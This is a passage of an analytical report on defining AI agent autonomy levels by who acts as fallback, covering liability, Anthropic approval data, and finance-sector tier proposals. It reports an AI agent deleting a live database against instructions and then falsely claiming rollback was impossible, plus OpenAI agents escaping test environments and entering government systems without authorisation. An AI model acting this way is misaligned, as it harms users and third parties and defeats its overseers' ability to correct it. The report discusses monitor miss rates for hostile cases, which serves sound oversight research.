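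At Levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user is mainly liable. At Levels 3 and 4, the agent makes more advanced decisions. A Level 4 agent may still have built-in checks, such as requiring a person to approve its plans or transactions. At Level 5, the agent pursues open-ended goals with very broad access and little human intervention, and the developer bears more of the liability. "Developer" here covers everyone who shapes the agent, including the company that built the underlying model.

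The brief is inconsistent about who is responsible at Level 3. Its summary says responsibility starts to move towards developers at Levels 3 and 4, but its main text keeps liability with users at Levels 1 to 3 and moves it away from them at Levels 4 and 5. Interface also considers strict liability, under which a party must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. It sees little case for this at Levels 1 to 3, a possible case at Level 4 if the checks are weak, and a stronger one at Level 5.

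The model for this shift is Britain's law on self-driving cars, but the analogy is looser than the brief suggests. In one passage, Interface describes users as liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. But under the 2024 Act, the user-in-charge usually stays immune until the time to respond to a proper takeover request has run out, so the British rule depends on a handover as well as on control. Interface lists the equivalent request for AI agents as a question for further research. It also acknowledges that no authority approves agents before their release, whereas British law requires such approval for self-driving cars.

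Interface wants users to keep some liability at Level 5, because they might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It also expects its scheme to encourage safer design. If Level 5 agents carried a heavier legal burden, developers might prefer to build Level 3 or 4 agents with explicit approval steps.

That incentive could also produce approval steps that protect only the developer. A vendor could add an "approve" button to the invoice agent, lower its level and leave the customer with more of the liability, even if the accountant had no practical way to check the hundreds of payments awaiting approval. Carmakers have a similar incentive to keep a capable system at Level 2. Interface partly guards against this by considering what control a user can realistically exercise, and by expecting developers to provide safeguards where human oversight is likely to fall short. A court would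 then need evidence of how people use the button, because the level alone does not show this.

If the invoice agent is at Level 5, its developer may have to pay for the loss, but the company's accountant is still the one who can ask the bank to recall the payment.

### The six scales compared

The evidence in the last column is mostly about the agent and its design. None of it would show that a particular company has someone who can notice a failure and act in time.

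| Scale | Defining question | Does it name the fallback? | Evidence needed to assign a level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | What role does the AI have in working with a person? | No, though a Level 5 system should know when to consult people | How people use the system, with capability as a guide to which levels are possible |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's flow does the model control? | No, "control" refers to normal operation | The structure of the program |
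| Cihon and colleagues | What can the agent affect, and how can people oversee it? | No, they leave it for future work | Source code, graded on five attributes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks can the agent do without help? | Partly, at A.2 and A.4 | A description of what the agent can do and what its principal still does |
| Feng and colleagues | What is the user's role? | Partly, since the Level 4 approver handles the failures that the agent reports | An autonomy case and tests of how the agent involves its user |
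| Interface | How much control does the user have? | No, it assigns liability instead | The agent's range of tasks, its access to tools, and who decides when and how it acts |

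## 2025 to 2026: how well people have served as the fallback for deployed agents

None of the six scales requires evidence that somebody can catch an agent's mistakes. Such evidence has begun to appear, and nearly all of it is about coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the results.

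### How often users approve and interrupt

Claude Code originally stopped before each command and asked the user for permission. Users could answer every request, or turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when something looked wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to above 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

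Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic plausibly interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but people interrupt for many reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures omit mistakes that users let pass, which is the opposite of the gap in crash records for Level 2 cars, where the mistakes that drivers caught are missing.

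The agent can also stop and consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent is uncertain when it is wrong, and the invoice agent was not.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was lower on complex tasks partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

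Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if only three requests in a hundred deserved a refusal. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they can be critical when they have something larger to judge. But a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach, not that they had found an error.

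About 62 per cent of users had also at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### What reviewers catch

To measure reviewers' errors on a request known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

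Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the full result:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
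| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have caught only six more dangerous commands than the 937 auto mode caught alone. Another 110, about one in ten, would still have gone through because both approved them.

Testers also got worse over a session, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Mackworth's vigilance studies found a similar decline in people watching for rare signals. These testers had an easier job in one respect, because the software showed them the dangerous command and waited for an answer. Clicking "approve" seems to be weak evidence of attention, as the Williston driver's touches on the steering wheel were.

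With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding her own company's database might do much better. Those who got through 50 requests may also have differed from the others. And Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

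It supports the result with data from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval on for riskier work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

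The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside Anthropic. The company still advises people to review changes to high-stakes systems themselves, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will do it well, at least when they answer one request after another.

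Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. The user is still the last fallback, because Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to take over work that is going badly and that they may not have followed. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem, but the coding agent at least waits for the user to answer.

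Such handovers may be rare. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that users are interrupted in about 7 per cent of chats under its own automatic review. People might examine a rare request more carefully than a frequent one, or they might be unprepared for it. Anthropic's testers saw frequent requests, so their results don't show how people respond to rare ones.

### Replit's agent deletes a database

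In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Lemkin was the assigned fallback in the sense that the agent was supposed to ask him first, and he was also the person who noticed the deletion. The agent acknowledged it when he pressed, according to Tom's Hardware. When he then asked whether he could restore the data, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the database. He posted about the loss and the recovery on 18 July, in messages that the news site LatestLY reproduced.

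Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback would reverse database changes, as the technology site The Stack pointed out. A means of recovery therefore existed before the failure, but Lemkin had asked the agent that had just failed, and its answer could have persuaded him to give up. A driver whose car misreads the road can look through the windscreen, whereas Lemkin's nearest source of information was the agent itself. Jack Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about recovery from AI errors, thought it lucky that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

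The freeze, like the road limits in Tesla's manual, was only an instruction, and the agent kept its access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most for the fallback because it does not depend on the user noticing anything.

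### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

The second case involved an agent that OpenAI had not released. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating a model that had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. In this respect, the case resembles Uber's test car in Tempe more than a customer's Tesla. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

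One of them entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following events from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Times below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
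| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent, which has the task of researching medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
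| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was the only one who could have stopped the agent, since nobody else knew it was running, and only Services Australia could repair the portal, but it had never agreed to be anybody's fallback. Neither did its part for 84 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell the agency, while the email sat unread for a day and a half.

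OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or had deleted anything. There was therefore no data to restore, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of the non-public statistics. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other bodies whose websites or systems were affected, including the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

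In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised to give immediate notice of future breaches, monitor more closely during training, and review test runs back to November 2025. A witness from Anthropic said his company would have told the government within days.

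OpenAI had started the review that uncovered the Medicare breach because its agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American technology company. In that case, OpenAI's staff saw a problem early, when models escaped their test environment in late May, but they let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings in the weeks before the break-in. OpenAI was not an effective fallback because it noticed the failures but did not act on them.

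Three failures cannot show how often human supervision works, because a failure that someone catches early seldom makes the news.

### Where agents are harder to supervise than cars

A driver on a motorway has seconds to react, but an agent can do damage faster than that because a single command can affect thousands of machines. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Code tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check stopped the commands before they ran, whereas an engineer reading a log would have learned of them too late.

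A driver also supervises only one car, whereas an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks on them when needed. If reviewers tire as they handle more requests, as the experiment suggests, four agents that all ask for approval will tire their supervisor about four times as fast as one. Automatic review avoids this by sending fewer requests, but the supervisor then knows less about each session. The engineer goes back to approving actions one by one when the work affects other teams.

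An agent's mistakes are also harder to see. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator had no alarm, but they could see the pedestrian. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the screen shows a completed payment, just as it would for the right one. To find the mistake, the accountant has to compare the payment with a record the agent did not produce. Checking everything this way could take as long as doing the work herself.

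Irreversible actions are uncommon but not negligible. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a night would take about four that nobody could undo. The rest can be undone only if somebody notices in time and knows how, and Lemkin nearly failed to find out how.

An operational design domain is hard to define for an open-ended task. An agent with internet access and a question about medical spending ended up in a government database, which a motorway driving feature could not do. The agent's developer can restrict which sites and tools it may use, but every restriction also rules out some legitimate work.

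Cars also harm outsiders, as the deaths in Tempe and Key Largo showed, but people at a crash scene know about the crash and can call for help. Services Australia did not know that an agent's failure had affected it until its staff opened an email. When an agent's failure reaches people outside the transaction, the user who is supposed to be the fallback may have no way to detect the harm and no authority to repair it.

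Stopping an agent is less reliably safe than stopping a car. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database as it goes. If somebody stops it halfway, the company has two incomplete databases and perhaps a website that works with neither. Engineers can group changes within one database so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they usually cannot do this across an email, a bank payment and a hotel booking.

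### Where agents are easier

Many tasks can wait for a person. An invoice agent can prepare a payment at two in the morning and hold it until nine, whereas a car cannot pause in the middle of a bend while its driver thinks. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return proposed code changes by morning for engineers to review. With tasks like these, nobody has to be awake when the agent makes a mistake, because a person checks the finished work before it takes effect.

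Users can also approve or reject an agent's whole plan before it starts, whereas drivers cannot review a car's steering decisions in advance. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that users read plans more critically than single commands.

Detailed logs make it possible to find a failure that everybody missed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it had records of past runs to search. The discovery came far too late to prevent anything, but an automatic search of the same records could run every hour. A rollback can also reverse some failures, as it did when Lemkin recovered his database, but no fallback can undo a crash.

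Automatic review has a role similar to that of emergency braking in cars. Unlike a human supervisor, it does not lose concentration, and in the experiment it was as good after 50 requests as before. It can still miss things, particularly when someone is trying to get past it. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 12 per cent of deliberately hostile cases before Anthropic strengthened the check and 7 per cent afterwards.

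All these advantages depend on someone having built and tested them. An agent with direct access to a bank account, no holding period and no reliable record of its actions has none of them.

### Which findings from Level 2 cars apply to agents

Data on agents now directly support some of the findings about drivers. The others may also hold for agents, but the evidence for them still comes from driving and industrial plants.

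| Finding from Level 2 cars | Support for agents |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisors pay less attention as uneventful work goes on | Direct, from one experiment by one company |
| People find ways around safeguards that interrupt them | Direct, from the settings of Claude Code users |
| People supervise less as they gain experience | Mixed, since automatic approval and interruptions both increase |
| People miss failures that raise no alarm | Individual cases, but no measured rate |
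| People who take over suddenly lack the information they need | Mostly analogy, though Lemkin's case fits |
| Skills fade when the automation does the work | Analogy |
| The nearest person absorbs the blame | Analogy, and both Replit and OpenAI publicly accepted fault |

Even the direct evidence leans towards software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and compare it with the previous version. An accountant can't test a payment to a plausible supplier in this way, and Anthropic expects oversight to develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The rates at which programmers catch mistakes could therefore overestimate how many she would catch, although she would have more at stake than a paid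 tester.

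## 2026: proposals that write the fallback into the level

A level that relies on human approval may have no real fallback if people approve almost everything the agent shows them. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem for banks and other financial firms. They define each level, which they call a tier, by what the agent does and by who or what is the fallback when it cannot continue. A firm that claims a tier must have evidence for both.

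The paper is a September 2026 working draft from MLCommons, a nonprofit known for its speed tests of AI hardware and software. MLCommons recently set up a working group on financial services. The lead author, Mike Hsu, once led the US regulator of national banks as Acting Comptroller of the Currency. The draft addresses a gap in US bank supervision left by the regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk, which leaves out generative and agentic AI.

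### Five tiers and a status for the rest

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously | Drafts one client email |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each change to the bank's systems |
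| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after the agent asks | Closes low-risk alerts about trades and passes on unknown patterns |
| T4 | Works without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system, which enters a tested safe state as far as possible and notifies a person afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |
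| U | Unprofiled | Undefined | Any agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified |

Hsu and colleagues adapted the tiers partly from SAE's levels, and the fallback column again has three main values: a person throughout, a person on request, and the system. The fallback alone doesn't separate all the tiers either, since T1 and T2 have the same fallback and differ in how much the agent does between human decisions. At T2, the approver must also see which account, file or other resource each action will affect.

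U is a status, not a higher tier. A firm with a U agent must fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. If the company with the overnight invoice agent never decided who handles a wrong payment at two in the morning, its agent is U, however well it matches invoices. Most of the earlier scales would have given that agent a level.

### Why the tier belongs to the deployment

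Two banks can run the same agent at different tiers. One might let it read test data in an isolated environment, while the other gives it credentials for live accounts. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach the tier to a specific deployment, made up of a version of the model, the software around it, its tools and credentials, the place where it runs, and a named owner. A vendor's test results can support a bank's claim to a tier but cannot establish it.

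A change to any of these parts can void the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a bank has a T2 agent that handles payment problems but is not allowed to move money. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent's profile until it repeats the tests. The two fully worked profiles, for a coding agent and an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, are valid for a month at most.

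An SAE level stays the same whoever sits in the driver's seat. The finance approach gives more weight to the people around the agent, so a bank that moves approvals to an overworked team could lose its tier even if its software doesn't change.

### When approval is a formality

A bank can set its software to require human approval for every action and still not qualify for T2. Hsu and colleagues require evidence that the approvals are substantive. If the logs consistently show people approving by reflex, they classify the deployment as T3.

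They propose to check how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequences. Reviewers should sometimes edit or reject proposals, but review times and rejection rates are hard to interpret on their own. If only 1 per cent of an agent's proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only about two more requests in 200 than one who never rejects anything. Quick approvals are ambiguous too, because an experienced reviewer may recognise a routine request at a glance.

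Planted errors avoid this difficulty. The firm occasionally shows reviewers a proposal that it knows is materially wrong, and software blocks the action even if they approve it. The firm can then measure directly how many of these errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Anthropic used the same basic method on paid testers, whereas a bank would test its own staff on their normal work.

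The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Fifty planted errors in a thousand requests would raise the error rate well above the 1 per cent in the example, and staff who know about the test may check more carefully. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They have not set thresholds for any of the indicators. They also want protections to stop employers from using the results to punish workers.

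Reclassifying a T2 deployment with careless reviewers as T3 corrects the claim about the reviewers, but T3 may not fit the agent. A T3 agent recognises when it needs help, whereas an agent built for T2 asks about every material action and may be unable to tell which ones need attention. If its reviewers approve everything, it has no careful approver and no useful way to ask for help, so U would describe its fallback more accurately. The paper suggests forcing reviewers to engage when specific hazards arise, which would help, but a deployment can become T3 without this.

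### Testing the handover and the safe state

At T3, the evaluator measures the handover itself:

- whether the agent asks for help in the right cases
- how long the person takes to acknowledge the request
- how long they take to gain competent control
- what information they receive, and whether the system preserves the state of the task
- what the agent does while it waits

The two times can differ greatly. An accountant could tap "OK" on her phone a minute after the alert but then need another half hour to work out which supplier is which. UN Regulation 157 similarly distinguishes holding the wheel from being attentive.

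A T3 agent must be able to tell the tasks it will solve from the tasks it will fail, because none of this helps if it does not know that it needs help. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* distinguishes this skill from calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Recent models are better calibrated, but their ability to predict which tasks they will fail has not improved consistently across benchmarks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not show which tenth of its work to check.

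At T4, the firm needs evidence of what the system does after a failure, including whether it halts dangerous actions, limits the damage, preserves important data, rolls back changes and recovers fully. For an invoice agent, a tester could cut the connection to the bank during a payment. The agent should stop, keep a record of which payments have gone out, and not pay the same invoice again when it restarts.

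Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 deployment with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable person as the fallback. Google reached a similar conclusion about cars after filming its employees on the motorway. The argument is plausible. The paper cites Bainbridge's analysis, experiments on complacency and research on takeovers in cars to support the claim that people can be unreliable fallbacks, but it has no data comparing agents at the two tiers.

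A safe state also does nothing about a mistake that nobody detects. Software can block a T4 agent from exceeding its spending limit or paying an unapproved account. But the agent could still pay the wrong supplier if that supplier is approved and the invoice is below the limit. That payment breaks no rule, so the agent can continue and the fallback never starts.

### Why the tier needs three more axes

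The firm can limit such mistakes in advance by restricting where the agent works and what it may do. The paper therefore puts the tier into a longer claim about a deployment D:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the tier, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited types of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent. The firm claims that the agent is reliable only within these limits, and a test could disprove each part of the claim.

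The *domain* covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance. An agent should recognise when a request is outside its domain and then stop, refuse or escalate. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to help with margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money.

The 12 *action classes* run from reading data to creating other agents, ordered mainly by how hard an action is to undo. Moving funds counts as irreversible, whereas placing a hold on an account is partly reversible. Ranking agents by action class can reverse their order by tier. An agent that reads data without supervision has a higher tier than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but it is less risky when judged by actions alone.

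The *controls* come from a catalogue of 55 and include spending caps, read-only credentials, logs, rollback and a tested off-switch. A tester checks that they work in the running system, since the agent's credentials may allow it to write even where a policy document specifies read-only access.

The invoice agent would still need a fallback, but a spending cap and an overnight hold on payments would make the fallback's job more manageable.

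A firm can support each of the claim's four parts with its own paperwork (Level 1), its own tests (Level 2) or tests by an independent assessor (Level 3). The overall assurance level is the lowest of the four. For example, if an assessor has tested the agent's domain, actions and controls, but the bank has only a policy document to show that people review the agent's payments, the profile is at Level 1. The assessor's tests cannot replace the bank's approval logs, because only the logs show how the bank's reviewers behave.

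### A fallback for software that AI rewrites

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) describes systems that can fall back to an older, trusted version of their own code, without having to hand control to a person or stop. The paper measures autonomy by an AI's authority to revise a system, not by the decisions the AI makes while the system runs. A learned model that constantly decides which data a server keeps in fast memory has no autonomy in this sense if people have to retrain and replace it.

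Tan defines three grades by what the AI may change. The AI adjusts settings at the lowest grade, rewrites the code at the next, and redesigns the system at the highest. The grades do not rank systems by their fallback, but once an AI rewrites code by itself, the grade requires a verified fallback that does not use AI. Every revision must also pass a verification procedure, and the system must have a detector for when adjusting settings is no longer enough.

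Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that manages the server's fast memory. The old routine stays available, and the system switches back to it if the new one performs badly. The worst case is then no worse than the old routine, as long as the switch is quick and reversible and the new code has not corrupted data the old code needs. An auditor can check the code change, the test record, the reason for the revision and the fallback routine in an ordinary code review.

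The method suits software whose performance a computer can measure continuously, but it is harder to apply to payments. A company could keep a simple rule that pays only when the supplier's registration number matches exactly, and return to that rule after an error. This would prevent some further mistakes but would not recover money already sent. A person or a system would also have to notice the error first, and Tan considers this kind of detection harder than the task being monitored.

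He supports his design with a comparison to cars, calling SAE Level 2 the "worst" configuration because it encourages trust but can't handle its own failures. He presents this as the car industry's hardest-won finding, but gives no data or citation at that point. The crash investigations and simulator studies support his point about attention, but they don't establish that Level 2 is the worst, since nobody has shown that it causes more harm than Level 3 or than driving without automation.

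Tan extends the comparison to learned models that run inside production software while engineers watch for problems. He argues that these engineers, like Level 2 drivers, stop watching and then have to step in at the hardest moment. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he does not measure how often this happens. His paper gives a definition and a list of open problems, and reports no trial of a system that meets the definition.

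### Permission below capability at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, start from agents already in use at ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. An agent's capability sets the highest permission it may have, and reviewers then choose a level at which the company accepts the risk. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent has to be redesigned. This rule would keep a weak agent from working alone even if nobody had built it to ask for help. The evaluation by Feng and colleagues could misjudge such an agent.

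One of Zheng and colleagues' systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A central agent passes each request to specialised agents, which look for gaps, read logs to find the cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because it can plan and carry out this work from a general instruction such as "find and fix data gaps". But the company allows it to operate only at A3, where a human supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene.

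Their reason is that an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it, reduce data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. They consider A3 acceptable because people can check the results against an independent record, each specialised agent usually takes only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. These reasons partly conflict, because a reversible repair can still do damage for weeks if nobody notices it was wrong. The independent check therefore matters more than the ability to undo.

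A second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is capable of C3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice (A2), partly because engineers cannot correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues expect that a human reviewer can catch a bad recommendation. But they say nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent record, which makes the reviewer's job harder than it is for the sensor data.

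Zheng and colleagues say both cases demonstrate that the framework is effective. The cases show that reviewers at a large company can use it to reach a decision, but the paper does not report how many mistakes the agents made, how many the supervisors caught, or what would have happened at a different level. Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation to future work.

Their permission levels also become less specific about the fallback as autonomy increases. At A3 the fallback is the supervisor, and at A4 people remain available for exceptions. At A5 the agent works without human intervention or a routine way to reverse its actions. The organisation is accountable for the result, but the level does not specify who or what must act when the agent fails.

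### Rollback as the fallback

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies the SAE idea to the software that large companies run on. His five-level scale replaces the minimal risk condition with rollback to a stable state. An agent may act alone only if the company can reverse the action, either by restoring a saved state or by taking a tested compensating action. Otherwise, a person must decide, however minor the action.

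Goujon wants every autonomous action to be reversible within five minutes of the problem being detected. An error made at 2 a.m. and noticed at 9 could meet this target if the company reversed it by 9:05. The rule therefore ensures that errors can be repaired, but it doesn't limit how long the damage lasts. A bank payment that can't be reversed would go to a person for approval, which brings back the problem of careless approvals.

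Goujon's Level 3 requires a company to have enough people to handle the cases that agents pass on. This requirement addresses one weakness of human fallbacks that other scales overlook. Goujon, who works at IBM, presents the five-minute limit and his other figures as design targets and reports no empirical results.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the tools, not on whether someone approved it. They recommend having agents write to a draft that people can discard before it becomes the official record.

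Their example from practice also shows how the fallback can shift to someone else. A public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers first considered having an expert confirm each email, but dropped this step as the classifier improved. The agent now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low. When the classifier is confident but wrong, Safin and Balta rely on the recipients to notice the error. This makes the recipients the effective fallback, which works only because a misdirected document is easy to recognise.

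### What each proposal tests

| Proposal | Named fallback | What must be tested or assessed | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu and colleagues | A person at T1 to T3, the system at T4 | Approvals at T2, handovers at T3, the safe state at T4 | No pilot results |
| Tan | A verified version of the software that does not use AI | Every revision, and the fallback itself | No trial reported |
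| Zheng and colleagues | A supervisor at A3, people on call at A4, nobody at A5 | The agent's capability and the risk of the deployment | Two deployments, without outcome figures |
| Goujon | Rollback, or a person for actions that nobody can reverse | The means of reversal and the enforcement of permissions | No empirical results |

Only Hsu and colleagues propose to measure whether the people named as the fallback catch mistakes. They plan to check first whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Firms would then draw up profiles from their own documents and later test them, but could stop early if the profiles cost too much or do not help anyone make a decision. ExxonMobil already has supervised agents and a review process, so it could start more simply, by counting the bad repair jobs its supervisors stop and the ones they approve.

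## From 2026 on: what defining levels by the fallback would change, and the case against it

A company that counts the mistakes its supervisors catch can estimate what each possible fallback is worth. This example uses invented figures. An agent pays 10,000 invoices a month and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, at a cost of $2,000 per mistake. If c is the share of mistakes that the fallback catches or reverses, the company's monthly loss is:

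10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − c) × $2,000

With no fallback, c is zero and the agent's 50 mistakes cost $100,000. The company compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | c | Monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful clerk approves every payment | 0.9 | $10,000 |
| The company delays payments, and automatic checks reverse 80 per cent of mistakes | 0.8 | $20,000 |
| The agent flags 60 per cent of its mistakes to a clerk, who catches 90 per cent of those | 0.54 | $46,000 |
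| A careless clerk approves every payment | 0.3 | $70,000 |

The agent's capability is the same in every row. Having a clerk approve every payment produces both the smallest loss and the largest, so the company learns very little from a level that only names the clerk as the fallback. The company also has to test how many mistakes she catches. The payment delay loses less money than two of the three arrangements that use a clerk, but it would look like the riskiest arrangement on a scale that ranks agents by how much they do without asking, because nobody approves anything.

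A more accurate agent would also reduce the loss, but with the careless clerk, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent, a seventh of its present level, to cut the loss to $10,000. Greater accuracy might also make the careful clerk less careful, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. If the error rate halved but she caught only 60 per cent of errors instead of 90, the loss would double to $20,000.

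The formula leaves out the cost of the fallback. Checking 10,000 invoices over 21 working days means checking about 476 a day, or about one a minute for eight hours. A single clerk is unlikely to catch 90 per cent of mistakes at that pace, so the best row in the table may require several people. The delay needs less labour, but suppliers wait longer to be paid.

The company could also keep the careless clerk and add the delay. If the clerk and the automatic checks missed mistakes independently, the loss would fall to $14,000. If the clerk caught only mistakes that the checks would have caught anyway, the loss would stay at $20,000.

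### What companies would do differently

A vendor can state on its product's label what kind of fallback the product needs, but not the catch rate, because that depends on the customer's staff. The label on the invoice agent might specify a trained approver, the most payments one approver can check in a day, and what the agent does when no approver is available. The customer would then add the approver's name, working hours and latest test result.

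Large companies would need to automate much of this paperwork. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. They suggest giving such a platform its own profile, which would limit what any agent built there can do. Each agent's profile would inherit those limits and become void if anyone breached them. The platform's profile would cover only containment, so each team would still have to test the people who review its agent's work.

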